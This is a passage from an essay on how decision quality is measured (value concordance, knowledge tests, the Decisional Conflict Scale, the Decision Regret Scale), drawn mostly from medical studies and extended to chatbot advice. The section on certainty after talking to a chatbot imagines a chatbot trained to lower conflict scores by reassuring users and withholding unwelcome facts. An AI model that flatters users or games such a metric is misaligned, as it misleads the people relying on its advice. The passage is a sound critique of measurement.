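Part of this success may come from the wording of the questions. Asking women to rate the goal "remove breast for peace of mind" is close to asking whether they wanted a mastectomy. Women who had a mastectomy rated this goal at 9.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for women who had a lumpectomy. About 11% of the women skipped the question. Nearly all of them had had a lumpectomy, so the question may have made little sense to them. A model with a goal like this can predict treatment very well without showing much about why patients chose it. The arthritis model has a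 milder version of this problem because one of its two goals is avoiding surgery.

### The missing independent check

A knowledge test is much easier to validate, because facts have an answer key and some people clearly should know more than others. Clinicians did better than patients on the arthritis questions, as expected. In the Canadian trial, patients who had used the decision aid scored 68%, compared with 54% for those who had only the hospital's booklet. If these differences had gone the other way, the researchers would have known something was wrong with the questions.

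There is no gold standard for judging whether a choice fitted someone's values, and no group of people whose choices are known to have fitted. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such standard, as do the developers of the breast cancer instrument. Both teams therefore tested the prediction that people whose treatment matches their goals will be more confident about the decision and regret it less.

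The arthritis survey supported this prediction. Patients whose treatment matched rated their confidence at 8.7 out of 10, compared with 8.0 for the others. They were also more likely to answer "definitely yes" when asked whether they would make the same decision again (68%, compared with 52%).

These differences could have causes other than a better fit, including the treatment itself, so they are not good evidence on their own. The model classified 41% of the non-surgical patients as mismatches but only 18% of the surgical patients. These figures imply that about 59% of the mismatched patients had gone without surgery, compared with 31% of the matched ones. So if surgery makes people happier with their decision because it relieves their pain, the matched group will be happier on average even if the score measures nothing.

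If 70% of surgical patients and 50% of other patients would definitely decide the same way again, regardless of fit, the matched group would be ahead by five or six percentage points. The real gap was 16 points, so treatment probably explains only part of it, but the researchers didn't adjust for treatment when they compared the two groups.

Satisfaction might also produce the match, rather than result from it. Imagine two women who both dreaded an operation and had one. A year later, the first walks easily and rates avoiding surgery at 2. The second is still in pain and rates it at 9. If they both rate not being limited at 10, the model will count the first as a match and the second as a mismatch. Confidence and concordance would be correlated even though the two women had wanted the same things when they decided.

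Regret is also an imperfect test of fit, and better data would not change that. The hill walker who had a serious complication might regret a choice that fitted her values perfectly, and the man with the repair shop might come to terms with one that did not fit his. Even a perfect measure of fit would therefore predict regret only loosely, so a weak relationship between the two is hard to interpret. In the arthritis survey, more than half of the patients whom the model classified as mismatched said they would definitely make the same decision again. They may have adapted, or the model may have misclassified them.

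The breast cancer survey did not support the prediction. Women whose treatment matched their goals rated their confidence at 9.12 out of 10, compared with 9.07 for the others. More of the matched women would definitely have chosen the same operation again (91% compared with 85%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, meaning that nearly everyone was already so confident that the groups could not differ much. This is plausible, and since only about 40 women were mismatched, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. But if we blame the test whenever the result is negative, a positive result is only weak evidence that the score is valid.

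#### Health outcomes as a check

Another approach is to check whether people who choose well are healthier later. *Informed, Patient-Centered Decisions Associated with Better Health Outcomes in Orthopedics* (2018) followed new patients with knee or hip arthritis, a herniated disc, or spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal). The researchers surveyed them one week after they saw a specialist and again six months later, asking about their knowledge, preferred treatment and quality of life. Patients who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred had better health outcomes than the rest.

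This study improves on the earlier tests in two ways. It measures quality of life rather than the patient's opinion of the decision, so she cannot raise the result just by insisting that she chose well. Patients could also state their preference soon after the consultation, before they knew how treatment would turn out, so a good result is less likely to have influenced their answers.

The study is still weak evidence that concordance scores measure fit. It used a simple match combined with a knowledge test, so it provides no evidence about the dissonance score or the model-based score. It also didn't randomly assign patients to get what they wanted, so those who got it may have differed from the others from the start. For example, a patient who wants surgery may not get it because of a heart condition, and she would probably have a lower quality of life six months later anyway.

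Like other measures of later well-being, quality of life also has the weakness that the researcher picks the scale. If the man with the repair shop accepted more pain to keep his business, his decision would count against the score on this test.

A later trial has a similar limitation. The MGH Health Decision Sciences Center reports that among 1,124 patients with hip or knee arthritis, those who received concordant care had more confidence, less regret and less pain. The researchers randomised patients to one of two decision aids. Randomising them to treatment that clashed with their goals would have been unethical, so the comparison between concordant and other patients is still observational.

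### When the help resembles the test

Researchers can also check whether a concordance score rises when people get help that should improve their choices, such as a values clarification exercise. These exercises help people work out what matters to them in a decision, for example by listing pros and cons, ranking their concerns, or dividing a fixed number of points among them.

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such methods. Eleven trials reported how many people chose against their stated values. In the pooled results, that share was 4 percentage points lower with an exercise than without one (95% confidence interval 2 to 6 points).

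The most effective exercises were forms of multicriteria decision analysis, in which a person rates how much each consideration matters and a model calculates how well each option fits those ratings. Witteman and colleagues caution that these methods may do well because they show people how well the options fit their ratings, which is close to what the trials measured.

Suppose a chatbot asks the user with the job offer to rate four goals, adds up the points and tells her that the job suits her better. She takes it, and a researcher who compares her choice with the same four ratings records a match. She would get the same score whether she had typed in the ratings carelessly and followed the recommendation without thinking, or whether the calculation had helped her notice that she cared more about interesting work than she had realised, which is the purpose of such an exercise.

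The review's evidence on this question is mixed. In several of its experiments, adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating scales alone did not change concordance. Exercises that calculated the fit from people's answers increased it, as the caution would lead us to expect, but so did dividing a budget of points. In another experiment, a calculating exercise had no effect on concordance among parents deciding about a flu vaccine. Across the pooled trials, methods that showed people the implications of their values did not do significantly better than methods that did not.

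The 4-point improvement itself also calls for caution. People in 18 of the 43 trials made hypothetical decisions, and Witteman and colleagues say that such studies heavily influenced their main findings. Not every trial measured knowledge, so some people may have made choices that matched poorly informed values.

#### A trial without a recommendation

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that did not tell people which treatment suited them. They recruited 282 adults in the Netherlands who had had a cancer other than lung cancer and asked them to imagine having early lung cancer. Everyone read the same information about surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, which had roughly equal chances of survival.

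The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group did no exercise before answering the survey, and another ranked six considerations, such as side effects and the certainty that treatment had worked. The third did an adaptive conjoint analysis, in which they compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, each described by a combination of features, and indicated how strongly they preferred one over the other. The program chose later pairs based on earlier answers, estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and showed which features mattered most to that person.

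The conjoint exercise did not make people feel clearer about their values. On a 0 to 100 scale, felt clarity averaged 81 in the conjoint group, 85 in the ranking group and 82 in the group without an exercise, and the differences were not significant. Scores were high even without an exercise, which left limited room for improvement. But compared with people who did no exercise, those in the conjoint group had about 2.4 times the odds of stating a concordant preference.

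At first sight, this suggests that an exercise can improve people's choices without giving them the answer and without their noticing any benefit. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that concordance may reflect how clear people really are better than their own impression does. But the researchers had not planned to measure concordance. They devised the measure after they had collected the data, and they calculated it differently in different groups:

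- For the ranking group and the group without an exercise, they took the consideration that a person ranked highest and worked out which treatment it favoured. If the person put survival first, they used the second consideration, because the treatments hardly differed on survival.
- For the conjoint group, they used the consideration to which the program had assigned the greatest weight.

The two groups that the researchers scored by ranking did not differ significantly. Only the conjoint group, which they scored differently, stood out, so the gap may come from the scoring rather than the exercise. However, the design may have made the conjoint group's advantage look smaller than it was. People who did no exercise ranked their considerations at the end of the survey, after stating a preference, so they could have chosen a ranking that justified it. This would have raised their concordance.

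The conjoint exercise also changed what people preferred. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for radiotherapy, the conjoint group averaged 5.0 and the group without an exercise averaged 6.3. These averages indicate a shift towards surgery, although the paper's text describes a shift towards radiotherapy.

These problems also affect assessments of AI advice. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (2025), a trial of an AI-enabled decision aid, reports that 91.1% of patients who used the aid had concordant treatment, compared with 76.0% of those who received only educational material. To interpret a gap like this, a reader has to know whether the researchers scored both groups the same way and whether the aid showed patients which treatment fitted their answers.

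### No agreed measure

Outside surgery, researchers disagree even about what they should compare. In the care of older and seriously ill people, "goal concordance" means that care fits what the patient wants. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* (Chua, Berler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies and found 44 different measures. It concluded that a criterion standard, a trusted measure for checking the others, "remains elusive".

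Some studies used the same measure, so the reviewers counted 67 uses in all. In 40, researchers asked what outcome the patient wanted and then how far it had come about. In 13, they had patients or caregivers judge directly whether the care had respected the patient's wishes or achieved the desired result, without asking about goals. Only one relied solely on the simple match, which compares the treatment a patient preferred with the treatment received. None worked out a preferred treatment from the patient's answers and compared it with the one received, as the arthritis model does.

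The most popular approach combines the decision and its outcome in one score, so the hill walker would get a low score if a blood clot kept her at home. This approach makes more sense in palliative care, where doctors may want to know whether a dying patient was comfortable as well as whether she chose the right treatment. Chua and colleagues propose a model that connects the different approaches, but they say researchers still need to establish how closely receiving the treatment a patient wanted is related to achieving the outcome they hoped for.

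## Being informed and feeling certain

A person can get what fits his goals and still choose badly because he is wrong about the facts. Suppose a man with an arthritic knee would gladly have an operation if it gave him many years without pain. He believes that most artificial knees fail within five years, so he rates avoiding surgery at 9, asks for exercise and painkillers, and gets them, which counts as a simple match. But according to the answer key for the knee questionnaire, fewer than half of patients need the same knee replaced again within 20 years. His mistake affected both his ratings and his choice, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

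Studies of screening in pregnancy show that women's decisions can match their values even when they know little about the test. In *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, a randomised trial, clinics offered women a test for two inherited blood disorders. More than 94% of the women in each group favoured screening, and most had the test. But their knowledge was low, and only 30.6% met the trial's definition of an informed choice.

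### Testing what people know

The knowledge questions in the DQI are meant to catch mistakes like the one about artificial knees. The full hip and knee version has nine questions, each worth one point. Some have several parts that share the point, so a patient who correctly answers three of the four parts on what relieves knee pain gets 0.75 points. A blank answer earns nothing. Researchers convert the total to a percentage, but only for patients who answered at least half the questions. Sepucha and Fowler reason that people who skip most of a test are more likely to object to the survey than to lack the knowledge.

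An early version let patients answer "I am not sure". Researchers at the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center removed that option because they preferred to make patients guess, though they accept that more people may now leave questions blank. Lucky guesses will also raise some scores.

The endorsed measure for hip and knee replacement, which counts patients who know enough and clearly preferred surgery, sets the pass mark for knowledge at 60%. On the short version of the questionnaire, that means three correct answers out of five. Patients have to know:

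- which treatment is most likely to relieve the pain
- how long recovery usually takes
- how many people need the joint replaced again within 20 years
- how many have less pain after surgery
- how many have a serious complication within three months

Someone who answers only the first three questions correctly passes, even if she has no idea how likely the operation is to help or harm her.

Clinics survey patients about one to six months after the operation, so the test also depends on memory. A patient who knew the risk in March but had forgotten it by August gets the same score as one who never knew it. The calculation excludes anyone who leaves three or more knowledge questions blank or doesn't name a preferred treatment. If the most confused patients skip questions, the clinic will look better than it is.

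### Combining knowledge, attitude and behaviour

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice applies a similar idea to screening. *A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) defines an informed choice as one that is based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the person's values, and carried out. The measure has eight knowledge questions and a four-item scale of attitudes towards the test. Researchers compare the answers with whether the person had the test.

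Nadia, an imaginary pregnant woman, answers six of the eight questions correctly, has a positive attitude towards screening and takes the test, so her choice is informed. It would also be informed if she knew as much but had a negative attitude and declined. Every other combination is uninformed, including knowing a great deal and wanting the test but never having it.

That last case occurred in *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, a study of a blood test that looks for chromosome disorders in the fetus. Two women in the study knew enough, had thought about the decision and favoured screening, but did not have a test. The researchers classified their choices as uninformed, although a lack of information was clearly not the problem.

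These researchers added a fourth requirement, that the woman had deliberated. While 99.2% of the women acted in line with their values, only 75.3% met all the requirements for an informed choice. Of the 127 who did not, 60 had too little knowledge and 52 had not deliberated. Measuring knowledge alone would have missed the women who knew the facts but had the test without thinking about it, perhaps because it seemed routine.

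#### Where to put the cut-offs

Researchers have to decide how much knowledge makes a choice informed. On the original eight questions, the pass mark was the midpoint of 4.5, so a person needed five correct answers (63%). *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays* required five out of seven (71%), because its researchers considered the choice controversial and wanted to hold their counselling to a high standard. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* required four out of six (67%). Someone who knows 65% of the facts would therefore count as informed by the original pass mark but not by the other two.

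Even within one study, changing the pass mark for adequate knowledge can substantially change how many patients count as informed, though their knowledge stays the same. *Development and pilot of a decision-aid for patients with bipolar II disorder* reports that 30 of 31 patients (97%) had adequate knowledge when the pass mark was 50%, but only 24 (77%) did when it was 75%.

Attitude scores need cut-offs too. Women rated the anomaly scan from 1 to 5 on four pairs of words, such as negative–positive and frightening–not frightening. A total above 14 counted as a positive attitude and a total below 10 as a negative one. A woman who finds the scan very positive (5) and very reassuring (5), but also difficult (2) and frightening (1), scores 13. That counts as no clear attitude, though she may be quite sure that she wants the scan.

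The share of choices counted as informed can depend on how researchers treat people with neutral attitudes. *Couples' experiences with expanded carrier screening* reports that 86% of respondents made an informed choice about a test for inherited conditions they might pass on to their children. That figure excludes 25 people with neutral attitudes. If we include them and count their choices as uninformed, it falls to about 69%. Neither figure is wrong, because it is debatable whether a choice can match a neutral attitude.

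Some versions of the measure leave out whether a person's choice fits her values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found that some trials combined a knowledge score with whether people felt clear about their values and whether they could name a preferred option. A person could pass all three and still prefer an option that conflicts with her values. The review warns that an improvement on such a measure may only show again that decision aids teach people facts and make them feel clearer.

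### Measuring how certain people feel

In those trials, the score for feeling clear came from the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), a questionnaire on how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their values people feel. It has 16 items in five subscales. The DCS was the most common measure of the decision process in the same review, used in 47 of the 86 trials.

| Subscale | Items | What a person with a low score reports |
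|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | She knows the options and their benefits and risks |
| Values clarity | 3 | She is clear about which benefits and risks matter most to her |
| Support | 3 | She has enough support and advice, and nobody is pressuring her |
| Uncertainty | 3 | She feels sure about what to choose |
| Effective decision | 4 | She has made an informed choice that reflects what matters to her, is satisfied with it and expects to stick with it |

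*Effectiveness of a multi-facetted blended eHealth intervention during intake* (Metz, Elfeddali and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual scoring. Each answer gets between 0 points (strongly agree) and 4 (strongly disagree). The researcher averages the points across items and multiplies by 25, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean more conflict. Each subscale is scored the same way.

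A person who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 25 × (16 ÷ 16) = 25. Researchers commonly take a score below 25 as a sign that people will carry out their decision, and one above 37.5 as a sign that they may delay it or feel unsure. A study's scoring method is worth checking, though, because it affects the result. UC San Diego's *Decisional Conflict Scale* gives a version in which answers earn 1 to 5 points and researchers add them up, so the same answers would score 32.

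A user can also have a serious problem and still get a low total. Suppose the user with the job offer strongly disagrees with all three statements about support, because her family is pressing her to stay and she has nobody to talk to. If she strongly agrees with the other 13 statements, her total is 25 × (12 ÷ 16) = 18.75, well below the cut-off, even though her score on the support subscale is 100.

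Clinicians often don't have time for the full 16-item DCS, so there is a four-item version called SURE. People answer yes or no to whether they feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks of each option, are clear about which of these matter most to them, and have enough support and advice. A single "no" suggests decisional conflict. Researchers have validated SURE against the full DCS, but because both rely on what people report feeling, this doesn't test whether people who say they know the risks actually know them.

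The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, which distributes the DCS, reports test-retest and alpha coefficients above 0.80, so people answer it fairly consistently. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because feeling torn is normal before a first appointment but more worrying on the morning of an operation. But the review *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report when in the decision they measured conflict.

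### Feeling informed and being informed

The DECISIONS survey suggests that people often can't judge their own knowledge, so the three items on the informed subscale may be a poor substitute for a test. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) analyses answers from 2,575 American adults aged 40 or over who had made one of nine common decisions about medication, cancer screening or surgery in the previous two years. Respondents rated how informed they felt from 0 to 10, then answered factual questions about the decision.

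Thirty-six percent gave themselves a 10. People with higher knowledge scores were no more likely to do so than people with lower scores (odds ratio 0.94, where 1 means no relationship; 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.42).

The results differed by type of decision.

| Decision | Odds ratio for feeling extremely well informed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 0.58 | 0.33 to 1.02 |
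| Medication | 0.99 | 0.54 to 1.83 |
| Surgery | 3.07 | 0.90 to 10.54 |

The people who felt best informed about screening may have known less than the others, while those who felt best informed about surgery may have known more, perhaps because surgeons spend longer explaining an operation than doctors spend explaining a routine test. The intervals are too wide to be confident about either pattern. Some people also had two years to forget what they once knew, which would weaken any relationship between feeling informed and being informed.

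Trust in the doctor predicted feeling extremely well informed for all three types of decision. Lower education and lower income also predicted it for medication and screening. *Developing a measure of informed choice in cancer screening*, a thesis, found that people's attitudes strongly predicted how informed they felt, but their knowledge of the risks and benefits did not. When people rate how informed they are, they seem to be partly answering a different question, such as whether they trust the person who advised them or like the option they chose.

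*Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, a survey of 1,446 European cancer patients, found a weak relationship between feeling informed and being informed. About 70% of those who answered felt they had received enough information about their treatment options, but about one in four both felt adequately informed and said that their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. The survey counts these patients as misjudging how informed they were. Some of them may have been right, since an oncologist has little reason to discuss a combination that would not suit the patient's cancer. A question with a correct answer would have tested patients' understanding better.

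### What decision aids change

Decision aids are the best-studied attempt to improve both knowledge and certainty. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review of medical evidence published by Cochrane, pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

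| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (DCS subscale) | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (DCS subscale) | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Choice congruent with informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |

The changes on the subscales are modest for an individual. Each subscale has three items, so moving one answer by one step, such as from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", changes the score by 8.3 points. On average, a decision aid moved a person's answers by about one step on one statement in each subscale.

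The effect on congruence looks larger. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) puts the absolute difference at 18.6 percentage points, or about one more congruent choice for every six people who use an aid. Together with the ratio of 1.75, this implies that the share rose from roughly 25% to 43%, so most people still did not make an informed choice that fitted their values. The summary in Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in this result as only moderate because so few of the trials measured congruence. Those that did may not all have checked whether choices fitted people's values. In the 2011 edition, six of the eight trials behind a similar result used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, in some cases a version that did not check this.

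Decision aids made people both better informed and more confident that they were informed. This need not contradict the DECISIONS survey, because both averages can rise even if the people who learn the most are not the ones whose confidence grows the most. For example, one reader might learn the complication rate from a leaflet while another is only reassured by it. Choices can also improve without people feeling more certain. In the trial by Yılmaz and colleagues, concordance rose in the group that did the conjoint exercise, but decisional conflict did not fall.

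### Certainty after talking to a chatbot

Cochrane's search for trials ended in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other studies of knowledge and certainty described here are also medical. Whether their findings apply to AI advice is therefore open to argument. The DCS is a tempting way to study AI advice because its statements suit almost any decision. The user with the job offer could fill it in as it is, whereas someone would have to write a new knowledge test for her.

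Suppose she scores 50 before talking to a chatbot and 15 afterwards. The chatbot may have given her accurate rents and asked how often she really sees her parents, which helped her realise that she could still visit every other weekend. Or it may have told her, fluently and sympathetically, that she had clearly thought hard about this and that families adapt. After either conversation, she could honestly report that she knows her options, is clear about what matters, has support and feels sure.

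She could report the same if the chatbot had told her that rents in the new city were similar to her own when they were twice as high. The certainty reflected in her low score would then make things worse, because she would have little reason to check. The finding about trust in doctors gives some grounds for concern, because if trust in a chatbot works the same way, users who trust it will feel well informed whether or not they are.

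Good advice can also raise the score. If she was sure about moving and the chatbot pointed out that her new employer had just laid off a third of its staff, her score might rise from 15 to 45 even though she was much better prepared to decide. A company that trained its chatbot to produce low DCS scores would be rewarding it for reassuring users and discouraging it from telling them unwelcome facts.

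A knowledge test would help separate these cases, but its answer key has to come from a source other than the chatbot. Otherwise a user who learned the chatbot's mistakes would get full marks. The key also has to be current, or a user who learned a newer figure from the chatbot could lose a point for a correct answer.

#### The case for measuring certainty anyway

The DCS can still be useful for its intended purpose, which is to measure how people feel about a decision. Being torn for weeks is unpleasant, and it can also have bad consequences. If the job offer expires on Friday and the user is still undecided, she loses the job by default. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute reports that the scale distinguishes people who delay decisions from people who make them. Some of what it measures, such as pressure from others, is hard to learn without asking the person.

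But the link with delay is partly built into the scale. Four of the statements are about a decision the person has already made, such as expecting to stick with it. Someone who is still undecided might reasonably tick "neither agree nor disagree" for all four, which adds 12.5 points to her total even if she is content with everything else. Delay can also be sensible, since a user who waits to see the employer's accounts before answering has good reason to feel unsure.

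Evidence that less conflict leads to better results is limited. Metz and colleagues studied a programme in Dutch mental health clinics that prepared patients and clinicians to choose treatments together. Patients who reported more shared decision making also reported much less decisional conflict, and those with less conflict tended to have better treatment outcomes. But these analyses were exploratory, and patients who are getting better may simply feel happier about their treatment. In the randomised comparison, the programme did not reduce conflict at two weeks or two months, yet symptoms improved slightly more in the programme group by two months. That difference in symptoms only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0497).

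## Regret after the decision

People can feel certain about a decision and regret it a year later. Researchers commonly measure this regret with the Decision Regret Scale (DRS), a five-item questionnaire on distress or remorse after a decision. Regret is an attractive measure because the person who lives with the choice is the one judging it. But people report regret after they know the outcome, so it may depend on luck as much as on how well they chose. Most of the evidence is medical, though two studies from 2025 measured regret about relying on AI.

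### How the scale works

O'Connor (1996), in *Decision Regret Scale*, asks people to think about one decision they made after talking to a health professional. They answer five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three of the statements favour the decision and two count against it, so the researcher scores the form as follows:

1. Reverse the answers to the second and fourth statements, so that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and so on.
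2. Subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25.
3. Average the five results.

A score of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most regret the scale can record. For example, the hill walker who had a serious complication after her knee replacement might fill in the form six months later.

| Statement | Her answer | After reversal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree (2) | 2 | 25 |
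| I regret the choice that was made | Neither (3) | 3 | 50 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Disagree (4) | 4 | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly agree (1) | 5 | 100 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree (2) | 2 | 25 |

Her points add up to 275, so her score is 55.

Some sources score the form differently. The instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in an online catalogue of research measures, omit the reversal and add up the points instead of averaging them. Under these instructions, the hill walker would score 175 on a scale meant to end at 100, and her strong agreement that the choice harmed her would count as no regret. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, a recent study, used a range of 0 to 20, on which she would score 11.

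### What the validation studies found

*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested the five statements on four groups of patients who had made different health care decisions. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, so patients whose response to one statement showed regret tended to show it on the others. The scores also correlated with other measures in the expected directions.

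| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | −0.40 to −0.60 |
| Decisional conflict | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Overall quality of life | −0.25 to −0.27 |

These results are good evidence that the scale measures how people feel about a decision when they look back on it, but much weaker evidence that it measures how good the decision was. Satisfaction is close to the opposite of regret, so the two should be correlated, and none of these measures compares the choice with what the patient wanted.

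Not every study has found such a high alpha. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reported an alpha of 0.74 among 704 hospital patients in southern China. In the lung cancer study, alpha was only 0.401, and the researchers warned readers to treat all their regret results with caution.

The two reversed statements may be part of the problem. Fewer than 1% of the Chinese patients disagreed that they had made the right decision, yet about 18% agreed that they regretted the choice. Some may have meant both answers, since a person can regret an operation that was the right choice. But the answers fit a model in which all five statements measure one thing only after the researchers allowed the two reversed statements to have something extra in common, which they attributed to the wording.

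Careless answers can greatly distort regret scores. A patient who is happy with her decision but ticks "agree" for every statement, without noticing that two are negative, scores 45.

### Where the cut-off of 25 comes from

Researchers often treat a score above 25 as a sign of serious regret. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a study of weight-loss surgery before kidney transplants, counts 0 as no regret, 1 to 25 as mild regret and anything higher as moderate to strong regret.

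Xu and colleagues trace this cut-off to an earlier study by Sheehan and others, and say that little clinical evidence supports it. They tried to test it by checking which regret score best identified patients with signs of depression. The best cut-off was again 25, but the scale separated patients with and without these signs poorly, with a c-statistic of 0.64 (guessing would score 0.5). Depression is also an odd standard for regret, because people become depressed for many reasons unrelated to a medical decision.

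*Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* used the same method, but with prolonged, severe grief in place of depression. Its best cut-off was 43, so a family caregiver who scored 35 would have serious regret by the usual rule but not by this one.

The scale's scoring is another reason for doubt. A patient who agrees with all three favourable statements and disagrees with both unfavourable ones scores exactly 25, and changing one of those answers to "neither agree nor disagree" raises her score to 30. So a patient who thinks she made a wise decision, does not regret it and would make it again can fall in the "moderate to strong" group because she isn't sure whether the decision harmed her.

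This affects how we should read surveys that report a lot of regret. Naye, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2025), in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, analysed answers from 1,373 Canadians with chronic pain. The mean score was 28.8, and about half of them scored above 25. That is a base rate for this group, but it does not mean that half of them wished they had chosen differently. The researchers asked each person about the most difficult decision they had faced, so the figures probably overstate regret about ordinary decisions in pain care.

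Rates elsewhere vary widely. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, the mean score was 23.6 and 39% of patients scored above 25. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, a study of 108 men at least two years after treatment for prostate cancer, the mean was 11 and 12% scored above 25. The diseases and treatments are too different for this gap to show that the men with prostate cancer made better decisions. For the same reason, an average score of 20 among people who had asked a chatbot about a job would mean little without a comparison group who faced similar decisions.

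### Different things to regret

A single score also doesn't show what a person regrets. Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a decision aid for men choosing between surgery and radiotherapy (*Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects*). They used the DRS along with three new scales, one each for regret about the outcome, the option and the process.

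For the user with the job offer, regret about the outcome, the option and the process can occur separately. If she takes the job and is laid off after four months, she may regret the outcome while still thinking the job was the better option. If the job goes well but she hates living so far from her parents, she may regret the option. If she accepted in a rush without asking her partner, she may regret the process even though she is happy in the new city.

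A user may regret the option she chose, the process of choosing it, or the outcome, and only some of these regrets are relevant to whether her choice fitted her stated values. Regret about the option is the most relevant, because she is comparing what she chose with what she turned down. Regret about the process could reveal that an adviser hurried or pressured her, which a concordance score would miss. Regret about the outcome can come from a bad choice or from events that neither she nor the adviser could have foreseen.

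The Decision Regret Scale (DRS) mixes regret about the outcome, the option chosen and the way the person decided. Its statement about harm concerns the outcome, and its statement about making the same choice again mainly concerns the option. The statement that the decision was "wise" could refer to how the person decided or to what they chose, and people probably read it differently.

#### Feeling and judgement

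Regret can also be a feeling, a judgement or both. *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) tries to measure the two separately, using five statements about feeling, such as "I feel like kicking myself", and five about judgement, such as "I should have decided differently".

In one study, 180 psychology students wrote about something they regretted and then rated statements about it. A model that separated thinking you chose badly from feeling bad about it fitted the ratings much better than a model that combined them. The two elements were still closely related (a correlation of 0.67), as we would expect, because people who think they chose badly usually feel bad about it.

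The researchers predicted that the feeling element of regret would correlate with general distress. It did, but weakly (0.17). The correlation for the judgement element was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two correlations just missed statistical significance, so the study gives better evidence that regret has two elements than that they have different effects.

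The judgement looks more useful than the feeling for assessing advice. The hill walker may feel awful whenever she looks at her knee and still believe that she decided well. But luck can also affect how people respond to the statements about judgement. One of these statements is that things would have gone better with another option. The hill walker could truthfully agree, even though she decided well, because she would not have had the complication without the operation.

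Buchanan and colleagues distinguish regret from disappointment, which is about events outside a person's control. In principle, the hill walker should be disappointed about her complication without regretting her choice. Few patients are likely to distinguish the two when they fill in a form, and the DRS has no separate place to record disappointment.

### Four cases

Four imaginary patients who have knee replacements can illustrate how this affects the scores. Two knew the facts and chose surgery because it suited their goals. Surgeons talked the other two into an operation they did not want. In each pair, one patient recovers well and the other has a serious complication. The scores are invented, but each is what we might expect from such a patient's answers.

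| Patient | Choice | Luck | DRS score | As a measure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hill walker's neighbour | Good | Good | 5 | About right |
| The hill walker | Good | Bad | 55 | Much too high |
| A man talked into surgery who recovers | Bad | Good | 5 | Much too low |
| A man talked into surgery who has a complication | Bad | Bad | 90 | About right |

A scale that measured the decision itself would give the first two patients similar low scores and the last two similar high ones. On the DRS, however, the two patients who recovered both score 5. The scores are wrong for the hill walker and the man who was lucky, and they are right for the other two partly because those patients' outcomes happened to match the quality of their choices.

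The hill walker could reduce the error by answering very carefully. Suppose she strongly agrees that the decision was right and wise, strongly disagrees that she regrets it, and says she would do the same again with the same information. An honest answer to the statement about harm would still add 20 points to her score, so even a patient who keeps luck entirely separate from her decision would count as having "mild regret".

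Most people do not separate the quality of a decision from its result. The tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on chance, is called outcome bias. In a 1988 study by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants read about decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a risky operation, and rated the same decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. They were judging other people's decisions, whereas the DRS asks people to judge their own. But patients in pain have even more reason to let the result affect their answers.

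The lucky man's case is more worrying for anyone assessing an adviser. His regret score of 5 makes it look as though the surgeon who overrode his wishes advised him well, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The hill walker's high score at least gives someone a reason to ask what went wrong.

#### Does luck average out?

A reasonable defence of the DRS is that luck should matter less in large groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 people get a good result after good advice, and 60 of every 100 do after bad advice. If people score 5 after a good result and 55 after a bad one, the average is 15 for the well-advised group and 25 for the badly advised group. The averages would then rank the two advisers correctly, even though many individual scores would not reflect the quality of the advice.

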